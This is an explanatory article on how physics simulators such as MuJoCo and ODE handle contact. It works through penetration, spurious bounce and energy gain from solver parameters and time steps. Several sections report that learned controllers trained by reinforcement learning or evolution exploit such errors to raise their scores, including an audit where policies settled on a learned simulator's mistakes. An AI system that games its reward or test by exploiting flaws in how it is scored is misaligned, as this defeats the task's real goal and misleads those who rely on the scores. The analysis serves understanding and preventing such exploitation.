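# Soft-Contact Penetration and Spurious Bounce in Physics Simulators, and How Learned Controllers Exploit Them

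## What happens in a physics simulator when two bodies touch?

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is a program that computes how bodies move under gravity, motors and contact with one another. Game studios use simulators to produce plausible motion, and roboticists use them to test a machine before risking the real one. Researchers also use them to automatically produce controllers, or policies, which are programs that choose a simulated body's motor commands. Finding a good controller by trial and error takes more attempts than real hardware can withstand. According to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), it takes days or years of simulation, which means billions of calls to the simulator.

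Physics engines compute motion through the air quickly and well, but contact is harder. Many engines let two solid bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart. This push can be stronger than any real surface would produce, or return more energy than the impact put in. A controller trained in such an engine may come to depend on the extra force or energy.

Simulators must approximate contact because nobody can compute the physical processes behind it at the scale of a robot. Real contact forces come from repulsion between atoms and from microscopic roughness that catches and deforms as surfaces slide. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls practical contact models phenomenological, meaning that they reproduce the effects of contact without modeling the processes that cause them. These effects include keeping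 bodies from passing through each other and dissipating energy when they slide.

### One time step

A physics engine moves time forward in small jumps called time steps. In the example below, a simulated robot's foot is coming down on a flat floor, and each time step lasts 2 ms. The account follows MuJoCo, an engine popular in reinforcement-learning research; other engines differ in detail.

The engine uses the joint positions from the previous step to compute where every part of the robot is. Collision detection then compares the shapes. For the foot and the floor, it returns a contact point, a contact normal (the direction perpendicular to the touching surfaces, here straight up) and a signed distance. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the documentation chapter on the engine's mathematics, defines this distance as positive when the surfaces are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap,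 so a distance of −3 mm is a penetration depth of 3 mm. This geometry can be wrong, especially near sharp edges. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight ways to generate contact points in which none gave correct information in every test. No contact solver can correct these errors afterwards.

Next the engine adds up gravity, motor torques and every other force except the contact force, which gives the motion the foot would have if the floor were absent. The contact solver then computes the force that the floor must add. With several contacts it has to find all the forces together, because a push at the heel also moves the toe. In the notation of Beker and colleagues, slightly simplified, the relation is

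v⁺ = v_free + G f h

where v_free is the velocity at the contacts without contact forces, f is the set of contact forces, h is the time step and v⁺ is the velocity at the end of the step. The matrix G records how much velocity an impulse at each contact produces there and at every other contact.

Last comes integration, which turns forces into motion. Most simulators use a scheme called semi-implicit Euler:

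new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × h

new position = old position + new velocity × h

The contact force stays constant for the whole 2 ms step. If the force is too large, the engine cannot correct it until the next step.

### Why bodies overlap at all

Suppose the foot descends at 2 m/s and begins a 2 ms step 1 mm above the floor. With no safety margin around the shapes, the simulator detects no contact yet and applies no contact force. The foot travels 4 mm during the step and ends 3 mm inside the floor, where the simulator first detects the contact. The deepest overlap that can arise this way is speed times step length, which is 4 mm here. Halving the step halves this maximum but requires about twice the computation.

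An engine could instead calculate the exact moment of touch and stop there. These event-driven methods can be more accurate, but Beker and colleagues note that they typically need far more computation. Le Lidec and colleagues add that predicting collisions is intractable in complex scenes, which is why most modern robotics simulators advance in fixed time steps and handle whatever contacts exist at each step. They say step-by-step methods cannot avoid penetration errors unless the engine also projects bodies back out of each other, which requires repeated collision checks that take too much computation for most robotics work.

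An engine can also act early, on pairs of bodies that are close but not yet touching. This helps, but the solver still uses the geometry from the start of the step, so a foot that rotates quickly during those 2 ms can put a corner through the floor.

### Hard and soft contact

A hard contact model aims to forbid penetration and computes whatever force prevents it. The standard statement is the Signorini condition, which in its time-stepping form reads

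0 ≤ (d/h + v⁺) ⊥ f ≥ 0

Here d is the signed distance, and v⁺ and f are the velocity and force along the normal. The left-hand side means the surfaces must not overlap at the end of the step. The right-hand side means the floor can push but not pull. The sign between them means at least one of the two quantities must be zero, so the floor pushes only if the foot ends the step exactly on the surface.

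When the falling foot is 1 mm above the floor, d/h is 0.5 m/s, so an engine that acts before contact would slow the descent from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s and land the foot exactly on the surface. At 3 mm inside the floor, d/h is −1.5 m/s, and the condition requires an upward speed of at least 1.5 m/s. If the foot were a loose block, it would leave the floor at that speed and rise about 11 cm, even though nobody had specified a bouncy material. Beker and colleagues warn that removing an overlap in a single step can introduce large corrective velocities and make bodies jitter. Engines therefore usually spread the removal over several steps, using either a penalty spring that acts only during overlap or a position-correction term in the solver.

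Soft, or compliant, contact instead allows some penetration and computes a force that reduces it. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024) gives the simplest law, in which force equals stiffness times penetration depth during overlap and is zero otherwise. With a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, a standing foot that carries 500 N stays 5 mm deep in the floor, because the law gives no supporting force at zero depth. A stiffer spring makes the overlap shallower, but stiff laws need small time steps, as *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) points out.

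Overlap is a numerical error in a hard contact model and an intended part of a soft one, but the two look alike to an observer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of learned control for robot hands, treats the depth of overlap as a property of the chosen compliance, not of the engine. That is right for a soft model at rest, but it leaves out fast landings, where the depth also depends on speed and the length of the time step.

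### Why MuJoCo's contacts are soft

MuJoCo uses a soft contact model that is also convex. In a convex optimisation problem, any local minimum is also a global minimum. According to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), the engine solves one global optimisation problem for the contact forces, and penetration depth affects how much force each constraint can generate. Users adjust the contact response through two groups of parameters, solref and solimp.

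The MuJoCo developers defend soft contact first on physical grounds, arguing that the hard-contact model is also an imperfect approximation of reality. All real materials deform, and robot designers usually make the parts that touch the environment soft on purpose. When a compressed material pushes two bodies apart, the normal force and the separating velocity are both positive, which the strict hard-contact condition rules out.

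The second argument is computational. Hard contact with friction leads to NP-hard problems, which no known method solves quickly in every case. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) makes the same point about rigid contact and concludes that simulators trade physical realism against robustness and efficiency. The MuJoCo developers report that, for typical robot models, ten sweeps of a simple iterative solver give results that are indistinguishable from the exact optimum for practical purposes. Speed matters more here than in a video game, where real time is fast enough, because an optimiser that runs the simulator in its inner loop can always use more simulation.

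The remaining argument for soft contact comes from inverse dynamics, the calculation of forces from the motion they caused. When a robot pushes against a perfectly hard wall, nothing moves whether the push is gentle or violent, so the force cannot be calculated from the motion. If the wall yields a little, the motion corresponds to a unique force. Several methods for planning and for fitting models to data depend on this calculation.

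Le Lidec and colleagues dispute the physical case for MuJoCo's soft contact. They argue that compliance should be a property of the materials in contact, but MuJoCo derives it from a matrix of the bodies' inertia, scaled by a number close to zero. They find no physical justification for this and read the softness as a way to make the equations easier to solve. The developers could reply that users can fit the contact parameters to a real material, and the documentation does present the rich set of parameters as an advantage. But even if careful users can do this, that gives no reason to believe that the softness in any particular published model matches a real material.

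Le Lidec and colleagues explain that when a contact slides, convex models of this family can produce a normal force between bodies separated by a small gap. The gap equals the step length times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. For a foot that slides at 1 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a step length of 2 ms, it is 1 mm. The MuJoCo developers consider such effects small and of little practical relevance, while Le Lidec and colleagues regard their importance for robotics as unsettled.

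### Restitution and the energy of an impact

The usual measure of bounce is the coefficient of restitution, e, which is the separation speed after an impact divided by the approach speed before it. A lump of clay that stays on the floor has e = 0, and a ball that rebounds as fast as it arrived has e = 1. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a body that hits an immovable floor keeps a fraction e² of its kinetic energy. Some contact solvers take e as an input and use it to set a target rebound speed.

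The loose block from the earlier example arrived at 2 m/s and left at 1.5 m/s, so its coefficient of restitution was 0.75 and it kept about 56% of its kinetic energy. If the modeller intended no bounce, all of that rebound is spurious restitution, which is bounce that comes from the contact model or its numerical integration rather than from the materials. The block still lost energy overall, so a spurious bounce does not necessarily add energy to the simulation.

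Correcting an overlap in one time step can add energy if the body entered the overlap slowly. For example, if a 1 kg block is at rest 3 mm inside the floor, the correction can push it out at 1.5 m/s. The block then has about 1.1 J of kinetic energy, although lifting it 3 mm should take only 0.03 J.

A robot's energy balance must include the work done by its motors. A jumping robot can leave the ground faster than it landed because its legs push off, so a faster rebound does not by itself show that the simulated contact added energy. A rigid, motionless floor can add no energy, and an elastic one can return at most what it absorbed during compression. MuJoCo does not track a contact's deformation from step to step and assumes that every object has recovered its shape before the next touch, so no variable records the energy stored in the material. Whether the contact force returns more energy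 than it absorbed depends on the force law, its parameters and the time step. MuJoCo can calculate kinetic and potential energy, but only when the user turns that option on.

### How controllers get their scores

Reinforcement learning and artificial evolution improve controllers by running them and comparing scores. In reinforcement learning, a formula returns a number called the reward at each step, such as forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort, and the algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total. Artificial evolution keeps a population of controllers, sometimes along with the bodies they drive. It gives each one a fitness score, such as the distance covered in ten seconds, and creates the next generation from altered copies of the best. Neither method checks whether a force is physically plausible. If a contact throws the foot upward too hard and the robot travels further,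 the score rises as it would after a good stride. A designer who wants to prevent this has to measure penetration, contact force or energy and penalize it in the score.

The score also matters more than it once did. Abuelsamen observes that the older theory of robotic grasping produced a proof that a given grip would hold. Learned manipulation instead produces a controller that does well over many simulated attempts, and its score replaces the proof.

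Reinforcement learning can also exploit simulator errors unrelated to contact modelling. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a neural network that learned to predict a walking robot's motion from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which contained a fall. Controllers trained in simulators of this kind fell in at most 0.2% of 512 predicted episodes, but in all 80 episodes when tested with physics in place of the network's predictions. Reinforcement learning had settled where the simulator was wrong in the controller's favour, and the simulated results gave almost no sign of it. Because the fault was missing data and not overlapping bodies, these figures cannot be used to estimate how often controllers exploit soft contact.

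## How do MuJoCo's solver parameters set penetration and bounce?

MuJoCo has no setting for the coefficient of restitution. To make a floor harder or a ball bouncier, users change solimp and solref, which determine both penetration and rebound. A single contact follows a spring-and-damper equation that can be solved by hand. The solution shows that raising the impedance through solimp makes a resting body sink less but hardly changes how deep a landing body sinks or how much it rebounds. Those depend on solref.

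### The equation for one contact

Take a loose block that touches a flat floor at one point, without friction. Let r be its signed distance from the floor, which is negative during overlap. Let v be the rate of change of r, which is positive when the block moves up. The derivation uses three accelerations, all measured along the contact normal:

- a₀ is the acceleration the block would have without the contact (−9.81 m/s² if only gravity acts)
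- a₁ is the acceleration it actually has
- a_ref, the reference acceleration, is the motion that would correct the overlap in the way the user specified

The reference acceleration is that of a damped spring:

a_ref = −b v − k r

Here k is a stiffness and b a damping, both per unit of mass. In a plain penalty model this spring would supply the contact force directly. In MuJoCo it only sets a target, and the solver then finds the force. When one contact acts alone, MuJoCo gives that force as

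f = (a_ref − a₀) / (A + R)

A is the inverse of the mass that the contact has to move, so 1/m for a block of mass m. R is the regulariser, a positive number that softens the constraint by reducing the force. Users do not set R directly. They set the impedance d, a number between 0 and 1, and the engine computes

R = A (1 − d) / d

This makes A + R equal to A/d, so the force is d (a_ref − a₀)/A. By Newton's second law, a₁ = a₀ + A f, and inserting the force gives

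a₁ = d a_ref + (1 − d) a₀

The actual acceleration is therefore a weighted average of the target and the motion without contact. Writing out a_ref and moving it to the left gives the form that appears in MuJoCo's *Modeling*, the documentation chapter on how to build a model:

a₁ + d (b v + k r) = (1 − d) a₀

With d = 1 the block would follow the target exactly, and with d = 0 the floor would have no effect. The engine prevents both by keeping d between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

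An ordinary contact can push but not pull, so the solver applies no force when a_ref is below a₀ and the formula for f turns negative. This one-sidedness produces the rebound calculated below. An optional adhesion setting lets contacts pull, for sticky materials and magnets.

The derivation also assumes that the engine uses the exact value of A. By default it uses an estimate, which it computes once for the model's initial pose, averages over directions and does not adjust for coupling between joints. For a single contact, the resting depth is proportional to this estimate, so an estimate of twice the true value doubles the depth. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the errors are usually modest, but an estimate near zero can make a constraint almost infinitely hard and cause the simulation to diverge. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) lists an option to compute the exact value at each step, added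 in version 3.9.0 in May 2026.

### solimp: impedance as a function of depth

The impedance can depend on how deep the bodies overlap. Five numbers describe the curve, with the defaults 0.9, 0.95, 0.001, 0.5 and 2:

- d₀, the impedance at zero depth
- d_width, the impedance at a depth equal to the width and beyond
- width, the depth over which the impedance changes, 1 mm by default
- midpoint, the position of the curve's inflection point as a fraction of the width
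- power, the power of the polynomial that forms the curve; 1 gives a straight line

With the default midpoint and power, the curve is two parabolas that meet halfway. The impedance is 0.9 at the surface, about 0.906 at a depth of 0.25 mm, 0.925 at 0.5 mm, and 0.95 at 1 mm and deeper. A user can widen this 1 mm band to imitate a soft layer around a hard object.

The default impedance at zero depth, d₀, is 0.9, so a block that arrives at speed meets a sudden force. MuJoCo recommends d₀ = 0 for users who need completely smooth dynamics, for instance to compute derivatives, but bodies then rest deeper. With the other solimp and solref values at their defaults, solving the equation for a block at rest under gravity gives a depth of 0.37 mm for d₀ = 0.9 and 0.77 mm for d₀ = 0.

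### solref: time constant and damping ratio

solref sets b and k. In its usual format it holds two positive numbers, a time constant (timeconst) and a damping ratio (dampratio), with defaults of 0.02 s and 1. The time constant says how quickly the contact tries to remove the overlap, and larger values mean softer contacts. A damping ratio of 1 is critical damping, at which an ordinary spring returns to rest as fast as it can without overshooting. Lower values let it oscillate.

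The engine converts the two numbers as follows:

b = 2 / (d_width × timeconst)

k = d(r) / (d_width² × timeconst² × dampratio²)

These formulas include the impedance because the equation of motion multiplies b and k by d(r). With this scaling, the damping ratio is the same at every depth, and the effective time constant becomes timeconst × d_width / d(r). The default contact has a time constant of about 21 ms at the surface and 20 ms at depths of 1 mm or more.

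The damping ratio (`dampratio`) appears only in the formula for k, so lowering it leaves the damping b unchanged. A user who lowers it from 1 to 0.3 to get more bounce also makes the contact spring about eleven times stiffer.

### How deep a body rests

For a body at rest, a₁ and v are both zero, and only the spring and the load remain. If the impedance is constant, the equation reduces to

r = a₀ (1 − d) × timeconst² × dampratio²

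With gravity alone and the default solref, this gives 0.39 mm for d = 0.9 and 0.20 mm for d = 0.95. The default curve lies between these two values of d, so it gives 0.37 mm. A time constant of 0.1 s multiplies the depths by 25, to 9.8 mm and 4.9 mm. These figures are for one contact point. A box standing on four corners sinks less because its weight is spread over four contacts.

The block's mass does not appear in the formula, so a 1 kg block and a 1,000 kg block rest at the same depth. The engine scales the contact's stiffness with the block's inertia. For d = 0.9 and the default solref, the contact acts at rest like a spring of 25,000 N/m for the light block and 25 million N/m for the heavy one. With a penalty spring of 100,000 N/m, the light block would sink 0.1 mm and the heavy one 98 mm. Le Lidec and colleagues criticised MuJoCo's inertia-based softness.

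Motor forces count as part of the load because a₀ includes them. Suppose a leg presses a 1 kg foot onto the floor with 180 N, and the foot can otherwise move freely relative to the rest of the robot. Without the floor, the foot would accelerate downward at about 190 m/s². For d = 0.95, the formula then gives a resting depth of 3.8 mm, nineteen times that of an unloaded block. The depth under a standing robot's foot therefore depends on how the leg transmits the weight, and users cannot infer it from the values for a loose block.

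### How deep a landing sinks, and how much speed comes back

MuJoCo's documentation does not give a formula for impacts. The figures below come from solving the one-contact equation by hand, not from measurements in the running engine. The solution assumes constant impedance and continuous time, and at first ignores gravity.

With a₀ = 0, the equation becomes that of a free damped spring, and the impedance drops out. A body that lands at speed v₀ with critical damping reaches its greatest depth after one time constant:

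greatest depth = v₀ × timeconst / 2.718

With the default solref, a body landing at 1 m/s therefore sinks 7.4 mm, and the 2 m/s foot from the earlier example would sink about 15 mm. Raising the impedance from 0.9 to 0.999 would reduce the resting depth a hundredfold but would not change these two depths. Only a shorter time constant or a lower damping ratio reduces the landing depth.

The block rebounds even at critical damping, which normally prevents overshoot, because the floor cannot hold it back as it rises. This rebound is called spurious restitution. As the block comes up, the damping term grows relative to the spring term, and after two time constants the two cancel. From then on the equation gives a downward force, but the floor cannot pull, so the contact force is zero and the block coasts out. When the contact force reaches zero, the block is still 5.4 mm deep and moving up at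 v₀ × exp(−2), or 13.5% of the approach speed.

For damping ratios below 1, the coefficient of restitution is

e = exp(−2ζ × arccos ζ / √(1 − ζ²))

where ζ is the damping ratio. The formula gives 1 at ζ = 0 and approaches exp(−2) as ζ approaches 1. The table shows a 1 m/s landing with a time constant of 0.02 s, still without gravity. The last row uses the corresponding formula for ratios above 1.

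| Damping ratio | Greatest depth | Rebound speed, share of approach speed | Kinetic energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 mm | 74% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 4.0 mm | 45% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 mm | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 7.4 mm | 13.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 8.7 mm | 5% | 0.2% |

Gravity considerably changes the result for the default contact. It keeps pressing the block down, so at a landing speed of 1 m/s the contact force never has to become a pull. The block sinks about 7.5 mm, then rises to its resting depth over roughly a tenth of a second without leaving the floor. With d = 0.9, the block leaves the floor only if it lands faster than about 5.4 m/s, the speed it reaches after falling 1.5 m. This threshold is proportional to the time constant, so stiffer contacts bounce at lower speeds. With a damping ratio of 0.3, gravity hardly matters, and a block landing at 1 m/s still rebounds at about 42% of that speed.

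With MuJoCo's default contact settings, a loose block that lands at walking-robot speeds therefore sinks visibly but does not bounce. A noticeable bounce requires a low damping ratio, a much shorter time constant, a hard fall, or added force from motors.

### When the load changes during the contact

The force in a simple spring depends only on depth, but in MuJoCo it also depends on a₀, and therefore on what the motors are doing at that moment. The developers chose this deliberately because, they argue, a spring-damper that ignores the applied force introduces an error at every step and then has to keep correcting it. But this dependence also means that the contact need not return the energy it absorbed, even when the time step is very short.

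The 1 kg foot from before shows how a contact can return more energy than it absorbs. The foot lands at 1 m/s with d = 0.95, the default solref and its motor off. By the time it stops, 7.4 mm down, the contact has absorbed about 0.57 J. The leg motor then presses down with 180 N. The new resting depth is 3.8 mm, shallower than the foot's current depth, so the contact lifts the foot 3.6 mm against the load and does about 0.69 J of work. An ideal spring that had stopped the same foot at the same depth would push with only about 155 N, so the extra load would drive the foot further down. At d = 0.99 the contact would return about 1.3 J, so making the contact harder increases the discrepancy.

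The opposite timing, a heavy load on the way down and a light one on the way up, removes energy instead. These numbers are for one idealised foot. They show that a controller could gain energy from MuJoCo's contact by choosing when to push, which would look much like ordinary leg work, but they do not show that any trained controller has learned to do this.

### When two bodies have different parameters

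Each shape has its own contact parameters, but a contact between two shapes needs a single set. The user can specify values explicitly for a particular pair of shapes. Otherwise, MuJoCo takes solref and solimp from the shape with the higher priority. If the priorities are equal, it averages the two shapes' values, using weights the user can set with the solmix parameter.

The averaging can undo a deliberate choice of d₀. If a user sets d₀ = 0 on a foot for smooth dynamics but leaves the floor at 0.9, equal weights give the contact d₀ = 0.45. A published robot model can therefore behave differently on a floor defined in another model, even if the robot's own file is unchanged. Users can also override the parameters of all contacts while a simulation runs, for example to soften contacts early in an optimisation.

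Converting a model between engines can also change its contact behavior unexpectedly. Newton, a physics engine that can pass its models to MuJoCo, converts each shape's stiffness and damping to a time constant and a damping ratio. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, it uses MuJoCo's defaults of 0.02 and 1 if either the stiffness or the damping is zero or negative. A user who sets damping to zero to get an elastic ball would therefore get a critically damped one.

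Two more parameters, margin and gap, set where contact begins, and both default to zero. Forces start when the distance between two surfaces falls below the margin, and r in the equations above is that distance minus the margin. The gap is an extra zone outside the margin where the engine records a contact but applies no force. Custom code and adhesive contacts use this zone.

A margin of 3 mm reduces geometric overlap without changing how the contact compresses. With this margin, a loose block on the default contact rests about 2.6 mm above the floor, so a check for overlap finds nothing. In a 1 m/s landing, the block overlaps the floor by about 4.5 mm instead of 7.5 mm.

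These definitions date from 2026, and older guides give different ones. Until version 3.9.0, margin set the distance at which the engine detected a contact, and forces began at margin minus gap. In MuJoCo's own example, a shape with margin and gap both at 0.1 now needs a margin of 0 and a gap of 0.1 to behave as it did. Without that change, forces start 10 cm from the surface. Since version 3.5.0, released in February 2026, the engine has also added the margins of two shapes instead of taking the larger one, so two shapes with margins of 1 mm now start pushing at 2 mm instead of 1 mm. Models that keep the default margin and gap of zero behave as before.

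### How short the time constant may be

A shorter time constant reduces the sinking, but because the engine computes the force only once per step, too short a time constant can push the body out too fast. MuJoCo therefore enforces a minimum time constant of twice the time step unless the user turns off a safety flag called refsafe. In the first example, the foot was 3 mm inside the floor at the end of a 2 ms step and still moving down at 2 m/s. With a time constant of 4 ms and critical damping, it would be moving up at 0.38 m/s after the next step, about 19% of its approach speed. With a time constant of 2 ms and refsafe off, it would be moving up at 3.5 m/s, faster than it came in.

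The rule checks only the time constant, but the stiffness also depends on the damping ratio. A time constant of 4 ms with a damping ratio of 0.3 passes the check, yet by the same calculation the foot leaves contact at about 4.2 m/s.

In September 2026 the developers added an optional integration method called "discrete", which computes the contact force and the step together and evaluates the contact's spring at the end of the step. Its safety check compares the product of time constant and damping ratio with the time step. The developers say a contact would rebound on impact if the product is smaller, so the engine then replaces its spring with the stiffest one that gives no restitution at that step length. This check would catch the 0.3 case, but the older methods still use the older check. The discrete method adds some extra damping, which grows as the time constant shrinks relative to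 the step, and the developers describe it as new and subject to change.

### Elastic collisions and lost energy

solref also accepts two negative numbers. In this direct format the user supplies the stiffness and damping with a minus sign in front of each, and the engine scales them as

b = damping / d_width

k = stiffness × d(r) / d_width²

The default pair of 0.02 and 1 corresponds to a stiffness of 2,500 and a damping of 100. Stiffness here is acceleration per metre of depth (2,500 m/s² per metre, whatever the mass), not force per metre (N/m). For constant impedance, the resting depth is a₀ (1 − d) / stiffness. MuJoCo's documentation recommends the stiffness and damping format for fitting a model to recorded data because the two numbers do not interact.

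Setting damping to zero makes collisions perfectly elastic. In the continuous-time one-contact equation, this holds even with gravity if the load is constant, because the acceleration then depends only on depth and the block leaves at the speed at which it arrived. However, the other shape in the contact can override the elastic setting. When at least one shape uses the direct format, the engine ignores the weights and takes the smaller of each pair of numbers. A ball with zero damping therefore stays elastic on a default floor, but on a floor with a damping entry of −100, the engine uses the floor's value.

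In practice, users have trouble recovering the energy after an impact. In *Minimizing Energy Loss in High-Impact Simulations with Joint Limits in MuJoCo*, a question on the engine's GitHub forum, caba0404 described simulations of tensegrity robots, which consist of rigid rods held together by tensioned cables. The user had chosen settings that should conserve energy: no friction, an impedance of 0.999, zero damping, a stiffness of one divided by the time step squared, and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator, which MuJoCo recommends for energy-conserving systems. Total energy still dropped when the robot hit the ground and when its joints reached their limits, which the solver treats as frictionless contacts. Lower stiffness increased the loss, while very high stiffness caused an unphysical rise in total energy at impact.

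This is one user's account of one model, and GitHub lists the question as unanswered. The energy gain at high stiffness is what one would expect from a spring too stiff for its time step. The loss is harder to explain. At the stiffness caba0404 chose, a whole bounce lasts only about three steps and the integrator loses roughly 1% of a spring's energy per step, but that loss shrinks as the spring gets softer, whereas the loss caba0404 saw grew. The changing load described above may be the cause. Cable tension varies during an impact, so the contact can do net work even with zero damping, and a softer contact lets the rod ends travel further during the impact. That would fit the trend with stiffness, although the same mechanism can also add energy. Only a test that records the contact's work through an impact could settle which effect dominates.

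## How do other engines push overlapping bodies apart, and when does that add energy?

Most other engines separate overlapping bodies in one of two ways. Some apply a penalty spring force that grows with the depth of the overlap. Others compute impulses (force multiplied by the length of the step) that give the bodies a required velocity at the end of the step, and raise that velocity when the bodies overlap. Either way, a body can leave the contact with more energy than it had when the contact began. The amount gained depends on the time step, the parameters and how the overlap arose.

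### Penalty springs

The simplest penalty force combines a linear spring with a linear damper, a pairing that engineers call the Kelvin–Voigt model:

F = k δ + c δ̇

Here δ is the penetration depth, δ̇ is the speed at which it grows, k is the stiffness and c is the damping.

Suppose a 1 kg block lands at 1 m/s on a spring of 22,500 N/m with a damping ratio of 0.3 (c = 90 N·s/m). At first touch the force jumps from zero to 90 N, before the spring has compressed. Just before the surfaces part, the spring force is almost zero and the damper pulls the block back with about 33 N. Hunt and Crossley, in *Coefficient of Restitution Interpreted as Damping in Vibroimpact*, called the linear spring-damper model logically untenable because ordinary bodies do not pull on each other as they separate.

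If an engine sets the pulling force to zero, as MuJoCo does, the block leaves at 45% of its approach speed instead of 37%.

Hunt and Crossley instead made the damping depend on depth:

F = k δⁿ + λ δⁿ δ̇

For a sphere that hits a plate, n is 3/2. Both terms of Hunt and Crossley's law contain δⁿ, so the force is zero at first touch and returns to zero as the surfaces part. With a linear damper, the energy lost in an impact grows with the square of the impact speed, so fast and slow landings lose the same fraction of their energy. Hunt and Crossley argued that the loss should grow with the cube of the speed. Under their law, a light impact that loses 5% of its energy at 0.5 m/s would lose about 10% at 1 m/s.

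Choosing λ is difficult. Ramaswamy and Humbert (2023) point out that users can calculate k and n for elastic spheres from the material and geometry, but that no analytical method gives λ. Users have to infer it from a measured coefficient of restitution. Drake, a simulator for robotics research, uses Hunt and Crossley's damping, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*.

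### How the time step adds energy to a spring

An ideal spring without damping returns exactly the energy it absorbs, but a simulated one may not, because the engine holds the force constant during each step. The following example uses the same 1 kg block and 22,500 N/m spring, without damping or gravity. The engine takes 0.01 s steps and updates velocity before position.

Suppose the block starts a step exactly at the surface, moving down at 1 m/s. The depth is zero, so the spring force is zero, and the block travels 10 mm into the floor at full speed. At the next step the spring pushes with 225 N. Over 0.01 s, that changes the velocity by 2.25 m/s, from 1 m/s downward to 1.25 m/s upward. The block then rises 12.5 mm, which takes it out of the floor. It leaves with 56% more kinetic energy than it had on arrival.

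If the block instead starts the step 5 mm above the surface, it ends the step 5 mm deep. The spring then pushes with 112.5 N, which leaves the block moving up at 0.125 m/s and still 3.75 mm deep. A second push, of about 84 N, sends it out at 0.97 m/s. This time it has lost 6% of its energy.

| Height above the surface at the start of the step | Leaving speed | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.25 m/s | +56% |
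| 2 mm | 0.80 m/s | −36% |
| 5 mm | 0.97 m/s | −6% |
| 8 mm | 1.14 m/s | +29% |

The gain therefore depends on when in the step the body lands. If every starting height between 0 and 10 mm is equally likely, slightly more than half of the landings add energy, and energy rises by about 7% on average across all landings.

A controller can influence this timing. Extending or folding a leg by 3 mm before touchdown can change the landing from a 6% loss to a 29% gain. The controller can learn this without any information about the integrator, because better landings score higher and a deterministic simulator repeats them exactly. Evolved voxel robots, which are made of soft cubes, later exploited a coarse time step.

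This spring is not unusually stiff for its step length by a common rule of thumb. Catto (2011), in *Soft Constraints*, a tutorial for game programmers, advises at least four time steps per period of oscillation. The example has about 4.2. Catto also describes this integration method, semi-implicit Euler, as stable and energy-conserving, which is correct for a spring that stays attached. If x is the depth, v the speed into the floor, h the step length and ω² the stiffness divided by the mass, the method keeps

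v² + ω² x² − h ω² x v

constant from step to step. The last term is absent from the real energy, so the real energy swings above and below its correct value during each cycle. An attached spring takes a surplus back later in the cycle. A contact spring stops acting when the block leaves, and the block keeps whatever surplus it has at that moment. With a 1 ms step, the same spring would gain or lose at most about 0.6%.

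Adding damping can make the bounce worse. If the engine computes the damper force from the velocity at the start of the step, critical damping (300 N·s/m here) sends the block that started 5 mm above the surface out at 3.1 m/s instead of 0.97 m/s. The force acts for the whole step, so it keeps pushing long after it has stopped the block. MuJoCo's developers say they avoid plain spring-damper contacts because of instability.

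### Position correction in ODE

The Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) also avoids virtual springs. It uses hard contacts instead because, according to its *Manual*, such springs are hard to get right. ODE creates a temporary joint at each contact point, computes the impulses that satisfy all the joints, and deletes the joints after the step.

Fast bodies still overlap before the engine detects the collision, and ODE removes the overlap gradually. Its error reduction parameter, ERP, sets the fraction to remove in the next step, so the contact must reach a separating velocity of

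v = ERP × δ / h

The default ERP of 0.2 removes 20% of the overlap in one step. A block at rest 50 mm inside the floor would therefore move 10 mm, which requires a speed of 0.6 m/s at the 1/60 s step common in games. If the block kept that speed after the contact ended, it would rise 18 mm.

The block keeps this speed only if the contact ends early. If the contact continues, the overlap one step later is 40 mm, and the required speed is only 0.48 m/s. Gravity has by then slowed the block to 0.44 m/s, so the contact has to push again. A loose block therefore rises slowly out of the floor without hopping, though the solver still supplies the 0.49 J needed to lift it 50 mm. A robot can keep the speed by ending the contact sooner, for example by folding its leg or rolling its foot onto another edge.

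The FAQ in ODE's manual addresses why bodies bounce even when users set restitution to zero. It explains that overlap and its correction can look like a bounce whatever the restitution setting, and that the problem grows with the time step. The manual suggests smaller steps, a home-made variable time step, or a higher ERP, which makes the problem less visible. Raising the ERP works for shallow overlaps. At an ERP of 0.8, a 1 mm overlap requires a speed of only 0.05 m/s, but the 50 mm overlap requires 2.4 m/s. At that speed, gravity can no longer hold the block in contact, and it flies out of the floor.

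ODE's other parameter, constraint force mixing (CFM), softens the contact by letting the velocity differ from its required value in proportion to the contact force. The contact is hard when CFM is zero, and bodies sink further under load as CFM increases.

### The same parameters as a spring and damper

Although ODE's developers present their contacts as an alternative to springs, ERP and CFM together describe one. For a stiffness k and damping c, ODE's manual gives

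ERP = h k / (h k + c)

CFM = 1 / (h k + c)

Catto writes that he first took these formulas for hackery and then found the mathematics behind them. He started from a constraint that holds a body still, v = 0, and added two terms:

v + (β / h) x + γ f = 0

The term with β feeds the position error back into the velocity, a technique called Baumgarte stabilisation. The term with γ feeds in the constraint force f, so the body can move a little under load. Catto then compared the resulting velocity with that of a damped spring under implicit Euler, an integration method that computes the spring force from the position and velocity at the end of the step. The two velocities are identical if β equals ERP and γ equals CFM. Implicit Euler is stable at any stiffness and step length, so the softened constraint is too.

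The formulas can also be turned around:

k = ERP / (h × CFM)

c = (1 − ERP) / CFM

With ODE's single-precision defaults (ERP = 0.2, CFM = 0.00001) and a step of 1/60 s, the contact acts as a spring of 1.2 million N/m with a damper of 80,000 N·s/m. For a 1 kg block, this damping is more than thirty times critical, so the overlap fades without oscillation.

Halving the time step without changing ERP or CFM doubles the stiffness but leaves the damping the same. The resting depth, which equals load × h × CFM / ERP, falls by half. Changing the time step during a simulation therefore changes the height at which bodies rest. ODE's manual warns that objects on the ground will then jitter and may gain energy. Algoryx's *Creating stable simulations*, a guide to the AGX engine, also warns that varying the time step may introduce energy.

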